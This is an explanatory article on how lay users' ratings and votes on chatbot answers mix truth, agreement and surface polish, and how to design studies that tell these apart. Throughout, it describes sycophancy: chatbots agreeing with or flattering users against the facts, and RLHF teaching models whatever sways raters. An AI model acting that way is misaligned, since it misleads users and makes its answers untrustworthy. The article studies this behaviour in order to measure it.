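# What lay users measure when they judge chatbot answers correct

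## Who judges chatbot answers, and what they are asked

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions in ordinary language. Users judge its answers constantly, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, picking the better of two answers, filling in a rating scale, or doing what an answer recommends. Companies and researchers collect these judgments to compare models and to train new ones. Very often the judge is a lay user, someone with no expert knowledge of the field the question is about. Whether someone is a lay user therefore depends on the question, so a tax lawyer asking about a rash is one.

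Suppose someone with a bad cold believes, as many people do, that antibiotics will clear it up, and asks a chatbot which one works best. When the chatbot correctly replies that viruses cause colds, that antibiotics act on bacteria, and that the cold will pass by itself in a week or so, the person presses thumbs-down.

That click records a vote against a correct answer, but not the reason for it. The person may have thought the answer was false, believed it but resented it, hoped for the name of a drug, or found the reply curt. OpenAI also tells people who want to report a safety or legal concern about a ChatGPT message to tap thumbs-down first and then choose the type of issue.

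Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a page on the company's privacy site, describes what the company keeps when someone clicks a thumbs button in its Claude chatbot. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. After removing the link to the person's user ID, it may use the conversation to analyse the service, do research and train models. It does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations, so a reader of the record can see the mistaken belief about antibiotics only if it shows in that one conversation. Here it does, because the question assumed that some antibiotic would work. If the person had asked "Do antibiotics help with a cold?", nobody reading the record could tell what they had thought.

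Interpreting the click therefore requires knowing the ground truth, which is the independently established right answer, and the person's prior belief, which is what they thought the answer was before they read the chatbot's. The button collects neither. Agreement is a match between the chatbot's answer and the person's prior belief, whether or not either is right. Acceptance means treating an answer as correct, by saying so, rating it highly or acting on it. In the case of the cold, the chatbot's answer matched the ground truth but not the person's prior belief, and as far as the click can show, the person did not accept it.

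A different chatbot might have recommended amoxicillin. That answer would have agreed with the person and been wrong. A model that regularly answers this way is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with, validate or flatter the user when the facts do not warrant it. Definitions vary slightly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a model that seeks human approval "in unwanted ways". *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also counts saving the user's face when criticism would be more useful. Under any of these definitions, agreement alone is not sycophancy. A chatbot should agree with someone who doubts that antibiotics help with colds, because that person is right.

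### The questions people answer

The simplest form of judgment is the correctness rating, in which a researcher shows someone an answer and asks whether it is right, or how likely it is to be right. It is the only common form designed to ask about truth, and it is used more in experiments than in products. ChatGPT once had something close to it. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), a study of the feedback features in ChatGPT's interface, found that in May 2023 clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down opened a window with checkboxes based on "helpful, honest, and harmless", a common summary of what developers want from an assistant. Honesty has some bearing on truth, but helpfulness and harmlessness are separate qualities, and users could leave the whole window blank.

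Trust and quality scales measure people's opinions of the chatbot or the conversation. In a typical set of items, participants in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the chatbot was knowledgeable about the topic, gave a balanced and objective perspective, was helpful, was easy to understand, and had been enjoyable to talk to. "Knowledgeable" is the closest of these to a judgment of truth, but people can rate a chatbot as knowledgeable even when it has been wrong throughout, if they don't notice the errors. Naveed and Fain asked participants about respect, trust and satisfaction. Trust is a judgment of the source, and someone can trust a source in general while doubting a particular thing it says.

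In a vote between two answers, people compare the answers instead of rating them on a scale. The best-known collector of these votes is Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to decide "which answer best fits your needs" and then choose the response they prefer. It does not mention truth. The votes feed public leaderboards, and Arena shares some of the feedback with developers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry covering 128,287 such comparisons, lists the scores as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 for either a loss or a verdict that both replies were bad. A win means that one person liked one reply more than the other, though both may have been false.

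Developers also pay people to vote, and their instructions differ a good deal:

- Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to choose the "more helpful and honest" response and told them that lying isn't helpful. Beyond that they mostly left the workers to their own intuitions. They assessed workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, which is a test of writing and curiosity more than of knowledge.
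- For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on six steps, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", or declared neither valid. They had to justify the choice in a sentence or two. They could check facts, though not with the help of a language model.
- For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries judged by their individual opinion, without an external rubric. Their instructions did contain the word "honesty", but it referred to the annotator, who was to be honest about their own preferences.

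The last of these is a reasonable design for its purpose, since its prompts concerned values, where there is often no ground truth. It is a mistake, though, to treat preference votes on factual questions as if the voters had checked the answers for accuracy.

Users are asked even less when they rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guideline from Amazon's design system, describes the two buttons as a way for users to say whether a response "was helpful or not". In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which covers a chatbot for software developers, users rated only about 0.6% of turns. In the version of ChatGPT that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied, users could not change their feedback after submitting it, even if they had since learned something new. The person with the cold could not withdraw a thumbs-down after hearing the same thing from a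 pharmacist the next day.

People can also show that they accept an answer by acting on it, without being asked to judge it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and describe some in which people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the chatbot's wording unchanged. This is a stronger form of acceptance than any click, and some users later regretted it. But actions are ambiguous too, because people act on advice they half doubt when they have little to lose by trying it, and ignore advice they believe when following it is a nuisance. Whoever collects the data also rarely sees the action and has to infer it from what the person types next.

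People judging chatbot answers are asked about preference, helpfulness, trust and enjoyment far more often than about truth. Indifference to truth is unlikely to explain this. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which respondents, asked what they want from AI, mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. A person asked whether an answer was helpful may consider its truth unprompted, since a wrong answer about medicine is no help, but the wording of the question doesn't guarantee it.

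### How judgments shape the next model

Developers also use these judgments to train models. They begin with preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person preferred. On these data they train a second model, called the reward model (or, in some papers, the preference model), to predict with a score how much people will like a given answer to a prompt. Then they train the chatbot itself by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error: the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The preference data contain people's choices but no independent record of which answers are correct, so the reward model learns to predict whatever swayed the raters, and the chatbot learns to produce it. If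 raters tend to mark down answers that correct them, the training makes the chatbot less likely to correct people. Developers now use much else in training, including synthetic data generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, but human feedback still plays "a central role", according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues.

Such feedback can also carry information about truth when people have supplied that information. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI collected ChatGPT users' feedback on non-factual answers, added more labelled comparisons, and used both to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the users' feedback and how much from the added comparisons.

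Chatbots are not yet reliable enough for users to accept every answer, so it matters what moves the raters. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% at maximum effort. On the page for the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm defines this rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model declined. The 59% is therefore a share of the questions the model failed to get right, not of all questions. It gave a wrong answer to 59% of those and a partial answer or none to the rest.

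The same page also gives a rough minimum for the share of all questions that GPT-6.2 Astra answers wrongly. The best accuracy the firm lists for any model is 79%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra must therefore miss at least 21 questions in every 100, and 59% of 21 is about 12 wrong answers. Everyday use should produce fewer errors, because Jackson, Keating and colleagues, who introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), filtered the questions to challenge the leading models and had the models answer from memory, without search tools. Models also vary widely, and the lowest rate on the firm's page is 4%. Still, a lay user who asks one of the leading models something obscure has a real chance of receiving a guess and may not recognize it as one.

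### Truth, agreement and the look of reliability

There are three candidates for what a lay judgment measures.

Ideally, lay users' judgments measure whether an answer is true. People may recognise a right answer because they know a little about the subject, can follow the reasoning, or look it up. To the extent that they do, their judgments can replace an expert's marking at a fraction of the cost. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 78% said they were confident in their ability to evaluate such systems and submit feedback about them. But the sample leaned towards young early adopters, and confidence about chatbots in general is weak evidence that someone can spot a false claim about antibiotics.

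Agreement is the second candidate: people may approve of answers that match what they already believed. A match with one's own opinion is often evidence that an answer is true, so this approval shouldn't be put down to vanity alone. If a person is right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions and a chatbot on 90%, with independent errors, they will both be right on 63% of the questions and both wrong on 3%. When they agree, the shared answer is therefore correct about 95% of the time. When they disagree, the chatbot is right on 27% of all questions and the person on 7%, so the chatbot's answer is correct about 79% of the time. The person has good reason to be warier of answers that contradict them, but not to reject those answers. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether someone was reasonably wary or gave their own opinion too much weight.

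The remaining candidate is the look of reliability, which comes from features that anyone can see without knowing the subject, such as a confident tone, technical vocabulary, a tidy layout, length or a list of references. In human writing, these features probably go with knowledge to some degree, because faking them takes effort. A language model can add them to a false claim as easily as to a true one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues credit a 2021 piece by Cotra with the worry that training on human judgments will produce answers that appeal to evaluators but are wrong. Agreement with the user and a reliable look could each cause this, but they call for different remedies. For example, hiding the user's opinion from the model might reduce sycophancy but would not change a confident tone.

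One judgment can reflect all three at once, and usually nobody can tell them apart afterwards. The thumbs-down in the case of the cold is unusually informative. The answer was right, so a person who was successfully tracking truth would have accepted it, and its conflict with what the person believed is a likely explanation for the rejection. If somebody who already knew that antibiotics do nothing for a cold gives the same answer a thumbs-up, the rating could equally reflect the answer's truth, its agreement with that person's belief, or the quality of its writing, which was probably good. A company with a million ratings like that would see high approval of correct answers and might conclude that its users can recognise the truth, when many of them had approved the answers because they already agreed with them. To separate the three, a study needs questions on which people's prior beliefs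 are sometimes wrong, and a record of those beliefs made before anyone reads the chatbot's answer.

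## Designing a test that separates accuracy from agreement

To find out whether lay users recognise correct answers, a researcher has to show them correct answers that contradict what they believe and wrong answers that agree with it. A good chatbot rarely makes the same mistake as its user, so the researcher has to produce these wrong answers on purpose.

### The procedure

Researchers first establish the correct answers, before any participant sees a question, because otherwise they can count approvals but can't tell which ones are mistaken. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) used published answer keys for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and hand-counted the beans in the jars they photographed for an estimation task. For free-text answers, someone must also judge whether the chatbot's wording matches the key. In *What Large Language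 Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had both a language model and people judge answers to 336 trivia questions, and the verdicts matched on 97% of them.

Each participant then answers the question alone and states how confident they are. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, which mainly had a different aim, participants chose an answer to each multiple-choice question only after reading the model's. Their choice matched the model's in 82% of cases, but we can't tell how many participants would have picked that answer anyway. This matters less there than it would elsewhere, because most participants could not have answered the questions unaided. Asking first also helps because, according to Bo and colleagues, people who see the advice together with the question have less incentive to think about it, which can make over-reliance look worse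 than it is. The confidence rating is needed because a forced yes or no produces an "agreement" even for someone who was guessing. People may cling to an answer once they have stated it, so a random group skips this step to measure how large that effect is.

Next, the researcher varies correctness and agreement independently. This takes a correct and a wrong answer to every question, matched in length and tone so that participants can't tell them apart by style. The researcher then randomly assigns which one each participant reads. Bo and colleagues did this with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Randomising correctness still leaves it linked to agreement. If someone is right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions, 70% of the correct answers they see will agree with them, but only 30% of the wrong ones will. To remove this link, the researcher can collect beliefs on a long list of questions, pick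 20 that the participant got right and 20 that they got wrong, and show correct answers to half of each set and wrong answers to the other half. That gives ten answers of each kind: correct and agreeing, correct and disagreeing, wrong and agreeing, and wrong and disagreeing. Researchers call this a crossed design.

In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) crossed truth with political slant in the same way. Democrats and Republicans judged 80 news headlines, with 20 true and 20 false headlines slanted towards each party. But party is an imperfect measure of prior belief, because a Democrat can doubt a claim that flatters Democrats.

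Finally, the researcher records acceptance by asking the same question about every answer, ideally how likely it is to be correct. Bo and colleagues counted participants as relying on the advice when they switched to it, so they dropped every trial in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. That makes sense in a study of changing minds, but it discards the cases where a chatbot confirms a mistake. Ratings of the chatbot as a whole don't recover those cases, because a single score can't be divided among the four kinds of answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes such a rating, which asks how likely participants would be to follow the advisor's recommendations in a real situation.

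### A thousand questions

A hypothetical example shows why the crossing matters. Suppose a user and a chatbot both answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The user is right on 70% and the chatbot on 80%, with independent errors. They are both right on 560 questions (70% of 80%) and both wrong on 60 (30% of 20%). Because each question has only two possible answers, they also agree when they are both wrong.

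| | Agrees with the user | Disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot correct | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Chatbot wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

This user accepts every answer that agrees with them and rejects the rest, without examining any of them. They accept 560 of the 800 correct answers (70%) and 60 of the 200 wrong ones (30%). A researcher who had recorded only acceptance and ground truth would see a difference of 40 percentage points and wrongly conclude that the user was fairly discerning. The columns of the table show that acceptance depends only on agreement.

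The 40 points measure how much the user knew beforehand. If the user's beliefs are right with probability p, a user with this habit accepts a share p of the correct answers and 1 − p of the wrong ones. The difference is 2p − 1, which does not depend on the chatbot's accuracy.

### Agreement as evidence

Agreement is still evidence of truth. In this example, answers the user agrees with are right 560 times out of 620 (90%), and answers the user disagrees with are right 240 times out of 380 (63%). The odds that the chatbot is right start at 4 to 1. Because the user is right 7 times for every 3 times they are wrong, their agreement multiplies those odds by 7/3, and their disagreement divides them by 7/3.

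A user who rejects every disagreeing answer rejects 240 correct answers along with 140 wrong ones. Rejecting a disagreeing answer makes more sense when the user is more confident. If the user's confidence is well calibrated, a disagreeing answer from this chatbot has only a 17% chance of being right when the user is 95% sure, but a 77% chance when the user is 55% sure.

All this depends on how good the user's beliefs are. The next table keeps the chatbot at 80% and changes only the user.

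| User's beliefs right | Agreeing answers right | Disagreeing answers right | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 63% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

At 50% the user is guessing, so accepting only answers that agree is no better than tossing a coin. The bottom row covers questions on which the user holds misconceptions, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds. There, an answer that disagrees with the user is more likely to be correct, so a user who accepts only agreeing answers will accept most of the wrong answers and reject most of the correct ones. Users can't easily tell which row they are in, but researchers choose the row when they choose the questions. Two studies of the same people could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one used general knowledge and the other used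 common misconceptions.

People can also use agreement to judge an advisor over time. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, start from the rate at which two independent judges agree on a yes-or-no question, ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are their accuracies. If a user is right 70% of the time and a chatbot 80%, they agree 62% of the time, so a user who took the agreement rate for the chatbot's accuracy would underrate it by 18 points. The user could still rank several chatbots correctly, because a more accurate one agrees more often with anyone who is right more than half the time. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and then heard from four virtual advisors. Participants gave more weight to the more accurate advisors, even the half who never learned whether their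 own judgments had been right.

This reasoning fails when the source shares the user's errors. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that people who judge by agreement will overrate advisors who make the same mistakes they do. A chatbot that repeated the user's opinion would agree 1,000 times out of 1,000 and be right 700 times, and the user would learn nothing from its agreement. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show in a mathematical model that even a small bias in people's own reasoning can badly distort whom they trust, provided they know little and believe themselves unbiased. By the formula for the agreement rate, someone who is right 55% of the time agrees with a coin toss on 50% of questions and with a perfect source on 55%. A worthless source would therefore look perfect to them if it leaned their way enough to raise agreement by five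 percentage points.

In a crossed design, the researcher makes half of the agreeing answers wrong, so agreement is no clue to accuracy within the experiment, but participants arrive in the habit of using it as one. Participants did something similar in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which kept an AI's advice 75% accurate whether or not its separate sources agreed with each other. They still took agreement as a reason to follow the advice. A crossed test therefore measures how much weight people give to agreement. Deciding whether they give it too much also requires an estimate of how often they and the chatbot are right in ordinary use.

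### Discrimination, tendency to accept and calibration

H is the share of correct answers that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers that they accept. The simplest measure of discrimination is H − F, and the simplest measure of the overall tendency to accept is the average of the two. A researcher needs both measures. Someone who accepted everything in the example would have H and F at 100% and no discrimination, yet would judge 800 answers correctly, against 700 for the user who accepts only agreeing ones. The percentage of correct judgments is therefore a poor guide to discrimination. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of research on false news, and cites an intervention that seemed to help people spot misinformation but had only made them call more headlines false.

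Many psychologists prefer the versions from signal detection theory, which Hubeny and colleagues use:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points mean more. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stronger tendency to reject. The user who accepts only agreeing answers has a d′ of about 1.05 and a c of zero. The difference in c between uncongenial and congenial items measures the effect of agreement. For Hubeny and colleagues' political headlines, the average d′ was 0.52 and the average difference in c was 0.66, so a headline's fit with the reader's party affected judgments somewhat more than its truth did.

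If participants give probabilities instead of a yes or no, the usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If participants only accept or reject answers, the AUC equals ½ + (H − F)/2, which is 0.70 for the user in the example. When it is calculated separately for agreeing and disagreeing answers, the same user's AUC is 0.5 in both groups.

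The calibration gap is the difference between how confident people are in a model's answers and how confident the model itself is. If readers give a set of answers an 85% chance of being right on average, and the model gives them 65%, the gap is 20 points. Steyvers and colleagues took the model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its answer, which readers never saw. Since a model can be overconfident too, they compared each kind of confidence with the truth, using the expected calibration error:

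ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |average confidence in bin m − share correct in bin m|

The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds how far confidence and accuracy differ in each bin, and averages those differences, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. The result doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the researcher also needs a plot or a simple average. A person can also be well calibrated without discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, someone who gives every answer from an 80%-accurate chatbot an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated. Steyvers and colleagues define the discrimination gap as how far people's AUC falls below the model's, and they found gaps in both calibration and discrimination.

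### A regression with both in it

A logistic regression estimates the effects of correctness and agreement together:

log-odds of acceptance = b0 + b1 × correct + b2 × agrees + b3 × correct × agrees

"Correct" is 1 when the answer is correct, and "agrees" is 1 when it matches the recorded belief; each is otherwise 0. Another invented user accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones when they agree with the belief, and 50% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones when they disagree with it.

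- b0 is the log-odds of accepting an answer that is wrong and disagrees. Here it is −0.85, which corresponds to 30%.
- b1 is the effect of correctness when the answer disagrees. It is 0.85, so being correct multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.3.
- b2 is the effect of agreement when the answer is wrong. It is 2.23, which multiplies the odds by about 9.3.
- b3 is the extra effect of correctness when the answer also agrees. It is −0.04, or practically nothing.

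Correctness raises this user's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points when the answer disagrees with the user and by 10 when it agrees. In log-odds the two effects are nearly equal, so the four raw percentages are worth reporting too. With the mix of answers in the 1,000-question example, this user would accept 78% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. More than half of that 33-point difference comes from agreement.

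Coding the variables as −½ and +½ makes b1 the average effect of correctness, b2 the average effect of agreement and b0 the overall tendency to accept. On a yes-or-no question, the user was right if the answer is correct and agrees with them, or is wrong and disagrees. Researchers can randomize which answer people see, but not which questions they get right, so under either coding the interaction b3 may partly reflect how easy those questions are. The model should also allow for differences between people and between questions, because each person judges many answers.

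In real data, b1 can be modest. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people, some of them doctors, received AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the advice contradicted their first judgment, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong, a difference of 14 percentage points.

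Sultan and colleagues fitted a similar model to 256,337 judgments of news headlines from 31 experiments. Readers were more likely to call a headline true when it suited their politics (an effect of 0.29), but the effect on their ability to tell true headlines from false ones was 0.10, with an interval that included zero. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found a larger gap between the two effects for politicians' statements, about 0.66 and 0.08. Agreement seems to make people more willing to accept a claim but not much better at judging whether it is true.

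### When agreeing is a fault

Researchers who score chatbots for agreeing with users have to check whether the user's claim was true. The chatbot in the example agrees with the user 620 times, but the user is wrong in only 60 of those cases, so a test that counted every agreement as sycophancy would greatly overcount the faults. Even those 60 aren't sycophancy, since the chatbot's errors were independent of the user's. To detect sycophancy, a researcher has to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. One of the benchmarks that Naveed and Fain ran does roughly this by testing whether a model abandons an otherwise correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one.

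Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built an automated grader on this principle in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and also applied it to preference data. The grader first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It flags a reply for inappropriate agreement only when the model fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a separate error, inappropriate pushback, so a chatbot can't get a top score by contradicting every user.

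### What to compare the chatbot with

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the comparison. About 1,500 people made economic decisions, such as how much money to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either had no chat, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's side. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than those who had no chat. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but as far as the data could show, its users ended up no further apart than people who had no chat. Comparing only the two chatbots might have led the researchers to conclude that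 sycophancy drives people apart.

Researchers therefore need a no-chat group to find out how using a chatbot changes people's decisions, and how often people would have changed their minds anyway. To find out what makes people accept an answer, they have to compare chatbots, because the no-chat group has no answer to accept. An ordinary chatbot is not a neutral comparison. In Naveed and Fain's benchmarks, the model without special instructions agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a version told to put accuracy first and 89.5% for a strongly sycophantic one. If people like the ordinary and sycophantic versions equally well, they may be indifferent to agreement, or the ordinary version may already agree as much as they want. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) addresses this by testing a default chatbot alongside one that gives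 confirming feedback and one that gives disconfirming feedback, in a task where 557 people tried to discover a rule.

On factual questions, comparing a chatbot that agrees with one told to disagree can still confuse agreement with accuracy. For the user who is right on 70% of the 1,000 questions, a chatbot that always agreed would be right 700 times and one that always disagreed would be right 300 times. Users who preferred the agreeable one could be rewarding its accuracy. The two chatbots have to be right equally often, which on yes-or-no questions means using as many questions the user gets wrong as questions the user gets right.

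## Measuring acceptance by how far people move toward advice

An accept-or-reject judgment doesn't show whether an answer partly persuaded someone. If the answer is a number or a probability, researchers can measure partial acceptance by how far someone's estimate moves toward it. The standard procedure, in use since the 1990s, is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the "judge", makes a first estimate, sees an estimate from an "advisor", and then makes a final estimate. The advisor may be a person, the average of a group or an algorithm.

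### Weight on advice

The usual measure is the weight on advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 beans, a chatbot says 160, and the person settles on 120. Their guess rose by 20, out of the 60 needed to match the chatbot's, so the weight is 0.33. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

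The weight doesn't show whether moving was wise, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. The weight here is 0.33 however many beans the jar holds. If it holds 120, the person moved exactly far enough. If it holds 160, they should have adopted the chatbot's estimate, and if it holds 90, they should have ignored the chatbot.

The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. Researchers drop those cases, and sometimes cases where the two are close, so the measure can't show how readily people accept answers that agree with them. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that when a judge moves away from the advice, researchers typically replace the resulting negative weight with zero, which raises the average. The effect is usually small, since few judges move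 away from the advice.

How researchers average the weights can greatly affect the results. For *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people on a university course play city managers and forecast such things as applications for a grant. They scripted the advice and labelled it as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. A single weight fitted to everyone's forecasts was 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for each of the others. Averaging the weights person by person gave 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert, which put the city's AI last instead of first. The fitted weight depends more on rounds in which the advice was far from the first estimate. If someone ignores advice 10 units away and moves 80 units toward advice 100 units away, their average weight is 0.40 and their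 fitted weight is 0.79. Weights from two studies are comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way.

### Why people discount advice

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 effect sizes from experiments with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way to the advice. They moved 32% when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. One analysis detected the small gap between low and neutral, but Bailey and colleagues treat the two as equal in their discussion. People seem to discount advice from an unknown advisor almost as much as advice from a poor one.

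Psychologists call this habit egocentric discounting, and they usually measure it against a benchmark of 50%. That benchmark is right if the judge and the advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent, because averaging then cancels out some of the error. More generally, for unbiased estimates with independent errors, the best weight is

best weight on advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

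Advice should get a weight of 0.8 if the advisor's typical error is half the judge's, and 0.2 if it is twice the judge's. By this standard, moving 48% of the way toward a real expert's advice may be far too little, and moving 32% of the way toward a poor advisor's may be too much.

Bailey and colleagues also conclude that the weight depends on how accurate the advisor seems, not on how accurate it is. The evidence that actual accuracy doesn't matter is thin, because they could code it for only 35% of the effects and left it out of the analysis that compared the predictors. People do respond to accuracy when they can observe it. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) describes an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which judges who learned the right answers as they went along gave a poor advisor a weight of 0.26 and a good one 0.52. Someone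 who asks a chatbot a medical question and never learns the right answer can rely only on their impression of the chatbot.

Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, had people estimate the number of coins in photographs. In their first experiment, with 50 participants, the average weight on advice was 0.24. Participants' confidence in themselves and trust in the advice together explained about half of the variation in how much weight they gave it. In later experiments, blurring the photographs raised the weight from 0.36 to 0.45, and participants gave an expert's advice a weight of 0.51 and a novice's 0.20. The expert's advice was also better, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

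One popular explanation of discounting is that people know their own reasons but not the advisor's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. In their first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw another participant's answers beside their own. For one country, the researchers presented the person's own estimate as the other participant's and an arbitrary number as the person's own. The 76 people who didn't notice the switch still favoured the number they believed was theirs, although any reasons they'd originally had supported the other one.

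Trouche and colleagues suggest that people are by default wary of what others tell them, because other people's interests rarely match their own, and that trust or a good argument can overcome this. If so, it is sensible to discount advice from a stranger who gives no reasons and who may know less or have something to gain. Discounting is harder to defend when those worries don't apply.

They hardly applied in the experiments of Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Eighty-nine people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and said how confident they were. They then saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisors, which had no motives to be wary of. One advisor matched the participant on everything, one was 20 percentage points more accurate, and one was 20 points less accurate. The other four differed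 from the participant in how confident they were or how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. The researchers used a statistical model to calculate the best final answer from the information the participant had at that moment.

People gave more weight to better advisors but still relied too much on themselves, and they fell furthest short of the best answer with the better advisors. Zonca and colleagues told 43 of the participants in advance how accurate they and each advisor were, and those participants made the same errors. Discounting advice was a mistake in this setting, and not knowing the advisor's record doesn't explain it.

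Asking people for a first estimate may cause some of the discounting of advice. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which discounting largely disappeared when people saw the advice before they could form an opinion. Lay users often ask chatbots questions they have never thought about, so they may accept the answers more fully than judge-advisor experiments suggest.

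### Advice far from one's own view

Early studies by Yaniv and others found that people give advice less weight the further it lies from their own estimate. This doesn't necessarily mean they are closed-minded, because they may still move further toward distant advice. Someone who moves 5 units toward advice 10 units away, and 30 units toward advice 100 units away, gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.3, but moves six times as far toward the second.

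Social judgment theory predicts that people reject opinions very different from their own, so they should move less toward advice once it is beyond some distance from their own opinion. A competing theory is that people respond to this distance as they do to the strength of a light or sound. They keep moving further as the distance grows, but each extra unit of distance adds a little less movement.

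Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) ran six experiments for *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. People gave less weight to advice that was very far from their initial estimates or very close to them. The absolute amount they moved kept increasing with distance, and Pálfi and colleagues report that a straight line described that increase best in five of the six experiments. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* similarly reports that far advice moved people further than near advice but received less weight.

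Schultze and colleagues made up advice to fit the distances they wanted, whereas Pálfi and colleagues used real advice from QCancer, a cancer-risk calculator. They asked 157 British general practitioners to read descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients and estimate each one's chance of having colorectal cancer, before and after seeing the calculator's estimate. The study is a good test of the distance effect, but its results may not carry over to lay users because the participants were experts.

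In Pálfi and colleagues' experiment, the doctors' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and they moved 10.2 points toward it. Each extra point of distance added about 0.78 points of movement when the two estimates were close, and about 0.58 when they were 50 points apart. According to the fitted curve, movement would start to shrink only at a distance of around 195 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. In an earlier study of simulated consultations, experienced doctors had said that they ignored such a calculator when it conflicted with their own judgment. The doctors in this experiment moved toward it even when it differed widely from their estimates, but they had volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms.

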